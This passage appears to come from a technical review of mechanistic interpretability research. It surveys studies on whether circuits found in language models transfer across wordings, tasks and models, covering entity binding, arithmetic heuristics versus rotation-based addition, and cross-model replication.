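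The criterion is also lenient about circuits that score too high. The eight-item circuit scored 1.98 on two-item lists, where the local circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-item circuit produces about twice the model's own effect. *Query Circuits* proposes a measure that penalises deviations in either direction. It equals 1 minus the score's distance from 1, or zero if the result is negative. On that measure, the local circuit would score 0.89 and the eight-item circuit 0.02. A stricter criterion would therefore turn some one-way pairs into failures in both directions, while repeating the search to find better circuits might turn others into successes.

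### Three ways to find an item in a list

Some one-way transfers probably do reflect the model's mechanisms, and researchers know most about what those mechanisms might be in entity binding tasks. Earlier studies of short lists suggested that a model finds an item by its position. Asked who loves pie in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model would locate pie in the second pair and then retrieve the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this holds for longer lists.

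They needed prompts on which different ways of finding the answer lead to different words. In one example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt, copied the residual stream at the last token, and pasted it into the run on the first. The model's new answer depends on what the copied vector contained:

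| What the vector carries | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A position ("the second pair") | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself ("pie") | pie |
| Nothing that affects the choice | tea |

They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. It is hard to tell whether the model holds a pointer to "pie" or has already selected "pie" as its output, so they ran a separate test to confirm the reflexive mechanism.

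In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups of three linked items, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Its signal was blurred there, and many answers came from groups close to the one it indicated, but the other two mechanisms made up for this. The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities.

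Circuits for long lists often work on short ones, but not the reverse. In Qwen, the circuit found on two-item lists scored 0.68 on eight-item lists, while the circuit found on eight-item lists scored 1.06 there. This could be because position is enough for two items, so a search on two-item prompts may leave out the components that the other mechanisms need. A search on eight-item prompts would include them along with the positional ones. The second mechanism in Rai and colleagues' prompts is probably the pointer, since those prompts name the item before its box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the lexical mechanism can't work in that order because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

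They didn't examine Rai and colleagues' circuits, so this connection is only a plausible guess. It also poorly explains the results for different positions. If the first and last items both depend on position, a circuit found on one should do fairly well on the other, but that transfer was the worst in the table. Perhaps the model marks "first" and "last" using different components. A list of eight may also be too short for the middle items to behave as they do in a list of 20.

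### Two unrelated tasks in one circuit

If a model mixes several mechanisms within one task, one might expect the search for a single circuit to go badly and return something with low faithfulness. Rai and colleagues checked this by deliberately mixing tasks that have little in common. They replaced half of the addition prompts with entity-binding prompts and ran the usual search, with the same limit of 5% of connections. These are the results in Llama-3.1-8B:

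| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does worse than no circuit at all on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit helps little with addition. But the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks is as good as the addition circuit at addition and better than the entity-binding circuit at entity binding. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covered two tasks.

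Of the circuit's connections, 28% also appear in both of the single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which had plenty of room for both because 5% of Llama's connections is roughly 50,000.

The result follows from what faithfulness measures. A low score can show that a circuit is missing something, but a circuit with two unrelated parts can still score high. The complete model, for example, has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, and nobody would describe it as a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues or anyone else reports that a circuit is 90% faithful on a dataset, two groups of prompts in that dataset may still each use a different half of the circuit.

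Mixing worked this way for all ten combinations of model and task pair with the main search method, and for seven of nine with a cruder method. One of the exceptions was addition with entity binding in Llama. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone.

The proportion of each task in the dataset matters too. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on sequence completion has negative faithfulness on indirect object prompts. A circuit found on a mixture with 30% indirect object prompts reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on that task alone, and with 40% it did equally well. A circuit could therefore miss a mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts in the dataset.

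One way to avoid the problem is to sort the prompts before searching. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each one, then found a circuit for each group. This completely separated different tasks, and it separated the versions in all seven pairs where circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those seven pairs, the circuits clearly divided the prompts between them, compared with two pairs when the prompts were split at random. But for pairs that transferred in at least one direction, sorting didn't consistently reveal more structure than a random split, so the method is best at finding differences that a transfer test would already have shown.

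### When do two circuits count as two mechanisms?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a search returns different circuits for the same task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, treat the differences as real. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The books on the table are". The prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They also saw differences between templates in Pythia-160M, and for the indirect object and greater-than tasks.

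One paper concludes that different templates activate different circuits. It argues that because people can phrase a task in endless ways, it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers the whole task, and changing a known circuit may have unpredictable effects on a new phrasing. In one case, a circuit that should push the model towards plural verbs shifted it towards singular verbs when patched into another prompt.

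Wu and colleagues' results suggest a less pessimistic reading, because the agreement templates formed two groups rather than one per template. If new phrasings mostly fall into existing groups, a few circuits might cover most of a task even though the possible phrasings are unlimited. They recognise that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit.

They also tested whether models with mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, use one circuit for all templates. In sparser models, circuits for different templates of a coding task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount. The sparser models may have had fewer components to share among all their tasks.

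Bayat Makou and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a different experiment. They kept the task and prompt layout the same and changed only how common the tokens were. Each prompt has five random tokens, then a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and the first five tokens again. The model should then produce the target. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

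The circuits differed in ways that looked meaningful. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare tokens were larger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits for common tokens reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Rai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between wordings.

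To find out whether the model really handles rare tokens differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They then added the connections found in only one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

In Pythia-1.4B, the extra connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other bands, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 0.010. The lowest efficiency in any model was 81%. So the connections that looked specific to rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones.

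Other tests gave consistent results. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough on their own to reach 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the model produced the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This rate was within half a percentage point of the rate for copying between two prompts in the same band.

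They call this pattern *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but do the same thing. They attribute it to redundancy. If several connections can each do the same job, the search can remove any of them as long as it keeps one, and small differences between the prompts affect which one it keeps. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band varied almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts from the other searches.

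### Overlap and function

The studies differ in two respects at once, so they don't contradict each other directly.

| Study | What changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The sentence template | Shared connections | Almost none between two groups of templates |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | How common the tokens are | Accuracy with connections from another condition | 81–97% of the gain carries over |
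| Rai and colleagues | Wording, length, position or labels | Faithfulness of a borrowed circuit | 43 pairs both ways, 86 one way, 7 neither |

Changing the template can change which words carry the information and how the model has to find it, which is a reason to expect different mechanisms. Replacing common tokens with rare ones doesn't change the rule for copying them. The token frequency result therefore doesn't show that differences between templates are also spurious. It does show that overlap between circuits is poor evidence for or against a shared mechanism, and Wu and colleagues mostly measured overlap. To settle the question for subject–verb agreement, someone would have to test the faithfulness of a circuit from one group of templates on the other.

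Circuits found on a single prompt need particular caution. In an example from *Query Circuits*, the search on one indirect object prompt failed to find a circuit that reproduced GPT-2 small's answer, but searches on paraphrases found small circuits that worked on the original prompt. Circuits found on different wordings can therefore differ because the search made a mistake. Random mistakes can't easily explain Wu and colleagues' result, though, because circuits within each group of templates agreed with one another.

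High overlap in components can also mislead, because the signals passing between them may still differ. Franco and colleagues traced the indirect object task in four languages and found that the circuits share many components, but that the signals are often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had no example of real specialisation to test their method on, which is the main weakness of their study. They tried to create one with a reversed version of the copying task, but the models got every prompt wrong. They found almost no specialisation between bands, but nobody knows how large a difference their tests would have shown if the model had used two mechanisms. The study also covers only one artificial task and one family of models.

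### Keeping the connection or keeping the component

Whether a circuit found on one wording seems to work on another also depends on which connections the experimenter leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 30 later components, and the search selects four of those connections. In an *edge-level* evaluation, only those four carry the head's real output, and the other 26 carry its output from a corrupted prompt. In a *source-level* evaluation, all 30 carry its real output because the head belongs to the circuit.

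Source-level evaluation gives higher accuracy because information can travel along connections that the search never selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the core of connections that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-70M, accuracy was 0.22 higher at source level than at edge level. The gap was largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.85, with accuracy of about 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. In that model, the shared core looks like an almost complete explanation of how the model copies a token only when it is evaluated at source level.

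These figures are for an incomplete core. Complete circuits already do well at edge level, so they have less room to improve. But a circuit moved to a new wording is often incomplete in this way, with the right heads and some of the wrong connections. It could then count as a successful transfer in a source-level test because the model supplies the missing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components. Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, for example, is a set of heads at particular positions, so its 87% score doesn't show which of those heads' connections matter. Rai and colleagues removed every connection outside the circuit, and would probably have counted more than 43 two-way transfers with a source-level test.

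## How was arithmetic traced to many narrow rules?

A circuit that transfers between wordings could still consist of rules that each cover a small part of the task. Arithmetic is a useful test case because it has a general procedure, adding the columns and carrying. Rai and colleagues' addition circuits often transferred between formats, but that doesn't show that the model follows such a procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons within the arithmetic circuit. They concluded that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

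### Locating the circuit

They studied Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226-68=", covering all four basic operations. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly and numbers that fit in one token, so the model produced the whole answer in a single step. They found the important heads and MLP layers by activation patching, replacing activations with those from other sums such as "21+17=".

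In Llama-3 8B, the first MLP layer processes each number separately. A few attention heads then copy the numbers and the operator to the "=" token. For example, L16H21 copies the first number and L15H13 copies the second. The later MLP layers produce the answer at the "=" token. A linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream only at that token, and only from layer 16 onwards.

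This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 when everything else was mean-ablated. The measure is lenient, because it divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the circuit gives the wrong answer. Even a perfect score wouldn't explain how the MLP layers do arithmetic, because the circuit includes every MLP layer in full.

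### Mapping single neurons

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n(x)\, v_n$$

Here $h_n(x)$ is how active neuron $n$ is on the input, and $v_n$ is a fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. So each neuron has a condition (the inputs that activate it) and an effect (the tokens that $v_n$ promotes). Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness in the later layers.

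They then drew a map for each important neuron, with the first number on one axis, the second on the other, and the neuron's activation at every point. On a map for addition, a rule about the first number appears as stripes parallel to an axis, and a rule about the sum appears as diagonal bands. They found five kinds of rule:

- *Range*: a number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
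- *Remainder*: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for instance when the result is divisible by 8.
- *Digit pattern*: a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- *Equal numbers*: both numbers are the same.
- *Several results*: the answer to a division is one of a few values, such as 4, 5 or 7.

Some neurons promote answers that fit the condition they respond to. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 responds to sums around 250, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. Other neurons seem to pass information to later layers. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 responds when the first number is at most 50, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322.

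To sort the neurons automatically, the researchers compared two lists of prompts for each neuron and rule. $R$ contains the $k$ prompts that fit the rule, and $N$ contains the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active. (For neurons that promote answers directly, they also took into account how much the neuron promotes the correct one.) The score is the overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|N \cap R|}{k}$$

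A neuron counted as implementing a rule if it scored at least 0.6. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons in Llama-3 8B matched at least one rule.

The same threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 0.5 on that rule by chance. For a rule that fits 1% of prompts, the chance score would be about 0.01. Even when a neuron barely passes, 40% of the prompts that activate it most don't fit its rule.

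### From rules to an answer

The answer to "226-68=" is 158. Each entry in the table is how much a group of neurons raises the logit of a possible answer. The kinds of rule are real, but the amounts are invented.

| Rule that the prompt activates | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Result is even | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
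| Tens digit of result is 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Last digit of result is 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Of these answers, only 158 fits all four rules, although no single rule is enough to identify it. Removing the evenness rule lowers its total to 2.5, which is still the highest. Removing the tens-digit rule lowers its total to 2.2, tying it with 168, so the model might get the answer wrong.

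### Removing the rules

Ablating one rule at a time only partly reduced accuracy, as expected if the model relies on many narrow rules. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on prompts that fit the ablated rule, and by less on prompts that didn't.

For each prompt, Nikankin and colleagues also listed the rules that should apply given its numbers and answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is the stronger result because the rules alone predicted which neurons mattered for a particular prompt.

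The 91% is the share of neurons that received a label, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's arithmetic the rules explain. The 200 neurons per layer achieved high faithfulness with their real activations, which contain more information than labels like "result is even". The researchers didn't test the rules alone by replacing each neuron with an idealised version of its rule, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression.

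The rules also explain the model's mistakes imperfectly. In a comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons. They should have had fewer if the model fails because too few rules cover a prompt. Together, the matching neurons promoted the right answer slightly less on the prompts it answered incorrectly.

### Tests that would have missed the rules

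The rules came to light because the researchers mapped single neurons over the whole grid of number pairs and also read from the weights which answers each neuron promotes. Most other tests would have missed them:

- *Faithfulness on new sums*: The circuit scored well on prompts that played no part in finding it. Any set of rules that together cover the range of numbers would pass.
- *Ablation over ordinary text*: Sums are rare in most text, so they would hardly affect an average.
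- *Output weights alone*: These would give away neuron 9208, which promotes a run of neighbouring numbers, but not neuron 10226.
- *Replication of the circuit*: All four models have the same layout, with a few heads that copy the numbers and later MLP layers that produce the answer. A general algorithm could have that layout too.

The rules themselves also replicated. In all four models, removing the neurons that matched a prompt's rules did more damage than removing other important neurons, although the effect was clearest in the Llama models. Both Llama models got 97% of additions right, compared with 30% for Pythia-6.9B and 23% for GPT-J. So a mechanism made of narrow rules can recur in separately trained models, and its presence doesn't mean the model is good at the task.

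### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. They propose that the models represent a number $a$ by its position on a line and on several circles:

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

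The period $T$ is how far you count to go once round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which points to 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, and the circles with shorter periods help to separate them.

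In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the model's representation of a number with their nine-part version. Patching in the original raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for their version and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. They also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, which kept about 75% of the performance with the real values. Nikankin and colleagues have no comparable figure for their rules.

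The account also has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find how the neurons combine the two angles. The representation of the sum explained less in Llama-3.1 8B, and they think this model probably uses modified algorithms. The nine-part version did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5. They tested only numbers below 100, and GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently.

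Periodic patterns alone would have been poor evidence for these rules. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear in how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM (an older type of network) had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear classifier could not recover last digits from the LSTM's number embeddings at all.

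### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this literature into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the same neuron can count as evidence for both. Suppose a neuron's activation depends on the sum $s$ as

$$\cos\frac{2\pi (s-5)}{10}$$

It is 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and −1 when it ends in 0. In the rotation account, this neuron reads one direction on the period-10 circle. The sorting procedure for rules uses only the sums that activate the neuron most, so it would label the neuron "result ends in 5".

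In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons like this in Llama-3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they moved that intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time.

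Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each responds to a narrow condition. For example, one period-5 neuron responds to whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Each neuron adds a vector on its group's circle, and the group's vectors sum to a vector that points to the right answer.

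For addition in this layer, narrow rules and rotation describe the same neurons at different levels. The two accounts still differ on whether the rules are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated, but these neurons work in coordinated groups. However, it is hard to see how a neuron that responds to equal numbers, or to division results of 4, 5 or 7, would fit into a rotation. A model could also have both kinds of mechanism; *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist.

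Some of the rules may also describe neurons that respond to an answer rather than compute it. The neuron for subtraction results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 of Llama-3 8B, but the answer starts to become readable around layer 16. If Llama computes the result before turning it into a token, as GPT-J seems to do for sums, this neuron may be responding to a result computed in earlier layers. Its map over the number pairs would look the same whether it computed the result or responded to it.

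### Narrow rules in many contexts

A narrow rule can still be input-general. The rule "if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5" covers only one of the 55 possible pairs of last digits, but it is true for every sum with that pair.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, that a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows this rule. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One produces an estimate near 92, the other uses the feature to compute the last digit, 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95.

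The researchers then looked at other text that activates the feature. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts the year of publication by, in effect, adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

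This is good evidence that the feature does the same job outside written sums, because nobody chose the texts to resemble the original prompt. But the researchers say only that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 where the feature is active, and they ran the replacement test on only one citation. They also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested the bag of heuristics across formats in three Llama-3 models. They searched separately for important neurons in symbolic arithmetic, Python code and word problems, and kept those that appeared in all three. They then took symbolic prompts that the model got wrong and gave these neurons the activations they had when the model solved the same problem as code or in words. Doing this with about 50 neurons per layer in Llama-3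 8B corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Using the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the activations of shared neurons, not from separate circuits. That may go too far, because the successful run had already computed the answer and these neurons help write it. Copying their activations could therefore supply the answer even if the formats use different computations earlier. The result is better evidence that the formats share a final stage.

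The descriptions of the neurons carried over between formats less well than the neurons did. Naganna and colleagues grouped the rules into broad families, such as remainders of the result, and labelled each shared neuron separately in each format. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, though the labels for any two formats overlapped by 0.75. A neuron with the same labels in every format may still follow different rules, since one family contains many different remainders.

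Štefánik and colleagues trained classifiers to read a number's value from Llama 3.2 1B's activations. Classifiers trained on artificial maths prompts did poorly on natural text, while those trained on natural text worked on both.

### Longer numbers

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not apply to models that split numbers into single digits, because column addition depends on separating the digits. But a model that stores a three-digit number as one token may still work digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in such models.

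Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a newer model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. It starts with the leftmost digit, so it has to know the carry before it has written the columns that produce it. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For a given column, the quantity is

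$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The hundreds column therefore has $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$, which gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651.

If $\Phi$ is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 0.05 too high, the carry becomes 1 instead of 0 and the digit comes out one too large. The final layer's activations fit this account, since they change smoothly with $\Phi$ and errors cluster in the regions between neighbouring digits. But this evidence is about how the model represents the carry, and many narrow neurons could still produce the estimate.

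GPT-J seems to make mistakes for a different reason. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers to sums are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the step that turns the sum into a token, because the neurons there also promote numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. Failing to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but the sums with such answers were no more likely than other failed sums to need a carry.

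## Does finding a mechanism in other models show that it is general?

Finding a mechanism in other models does not show that it holds on other inputs. All four models in the arithmetic study used narrow rules, so a mechanism can recur in many models even when each part of it covers only a small share of the task.

Suppose two models both complete the sentence about Mary and John by repeating the first name. A researcher who finds this shortcut in one model and looks for it in the other, using the same template, will report a successful replication. Swapping the two names in the sentence would have exposed the shortcut using either model alone. Conversely, a circuit may be fully general over inputs, handling every wording of a task, yet fail to replicate in another model that does the task equally well in a different way.

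### Shared training text

A model learns whatever improves its predictions on its training text. If the receiver comes first in 95% of the relevant sentences, repeating the first name works almost as well as the full rule and is probably easier to learn. Training any model on this text favors the same shortcut.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. A researcher thinks a mechanism is equally likely to be the full rule or the shortcut. If it is the full rule, a second model will have it with probability 0.9. If it is the shortcut, a second model trained on the same text will have it with probability 0.8. Finding the mechanism in the second model raises the probability of the full rule from 0.5 to only

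$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

Now suppose the second model trained on text in which the receiver comes first only half the time, so that the shortcut would recur with probability 0.2. The same finding then raises the probability that the mechanism is general to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. A replication is therefore the strongest evidence of generality when the shortcut would have failed on the second model's training text.

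Replications within a family of models rarely meet this condition. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that Pythia models of different sizes learn simple tasks after a similar number of tokens. One explanation they offer is that all Pythia models train on the same dataset, and so encounter each task equally often. Shared training data could also explain why models of different sizes learn the same shortcut.

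### What counts as the same mechanism

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- *Function*: components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. Successor scores test this, and heads in three model families passed.
- *Development*: the components form at a similar point in training.
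- *Position*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relations*: they interact with other components in the same way. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
- *Configuration*: their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strict requirement. Comparing the circuits in the other respects can strengthen the case or show where the two models differ.

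Trott then tested development and position on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went from a token to the one just before it, measured on a set of English stories. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

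The heads formed at very similar times. In most runs, the highest score began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the runs, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation. Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

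Trott also reports average correlations between the runs' development curves of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, before or just as the heads form. Any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The study measured where the heads attend, but not what they contribute to predictions. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if mechanisms don't correspond between such similar models, they are unlikely to correspond elsewhere.

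A mechanism's position can differ much more between models from different developers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, trained on different data. Largely the same programming concepts have dedicated circuitry in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this circuitry is around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and in layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model.

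### The same steps with different heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as the models trained on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

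Individual heads often changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost that role late in training, just as L11H0 took it on. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers studied the indirect object circuit in more detail. They asked how much of each step came from heads of the expected type:

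1. How much of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads?
2. How much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads?
3. How much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so a new head could replace an old one without lowering the score. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. But Pythia-160M used no duplicate-token heads, while other sizes did, and circuits tended to have more components in larger models.

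These results are good evidence that the general division of labour persists even when the heads filling each role change. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm is the same in detail, because the criteria for each type of head were loose. A head could count as a name mover if it passed a copying test on more than 10% of names. In GPT-2 small, the three main name movers scored above 95% on this test, and Wang and colleagues say only that the average head scored below 20%. For copy suppression, Tigges and colleagues used McDougall and colleagues' measure of how much of a head's effect on ordinary text is explained by copy suppression, again with a threshold of 10%. Many late heads in GPT-2 small score above 50% on that measure. Tigges and colleagues also required each head to affect the task, which excludes many ordinary heads, but a head can affect the task without having the role its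 label suggests.

Copy-suppression heads can also have opposite effects in different models while performing the same function. As in Dahiya and Blondin's study, these heads suppress the wrong name in Pythia but the correct one in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to the heads suppressing whichever name occurs more often, when both are already likely predictions. A researcher who looked only for heads that hurt performance on this task would miss them in Pythia.

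The study provides little evidence about whether the mechanism generalizes across inputs, because it used 70 indirect object prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator. Rai and colleagues later found that circuits for this task often fail on other wordings within the same model. Tigges and colleagues themselves note that nobody had described what name movers do across ordinary text.

### Four tasks in three models

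Xu tested models that have less in common: Pythia 1B, trained on The Pile, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, both trained on another collection, DCLM. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only some of the available MLP blocks (8 of 64 in OLMoE).

The four tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, continuing an ordered series, and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. For each task, Xu chose groups of heads by where they attend. Name movers, for instance, were the heads that attended most to the receiver's name relative to the giver's. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average and measured the change in accuracy. The table lists the group that Xu considers the main cause for each task and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

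| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Greater-than heads, −69 | None above 1 point | Previous-token, −6 |
| Ordered series | "Successor" heads, −38 | "Successor" heads, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Binding heads, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

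Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same main cause with a similar effect size, and that it makes no sense to look for a single circuit behind an ability across models of this kind.

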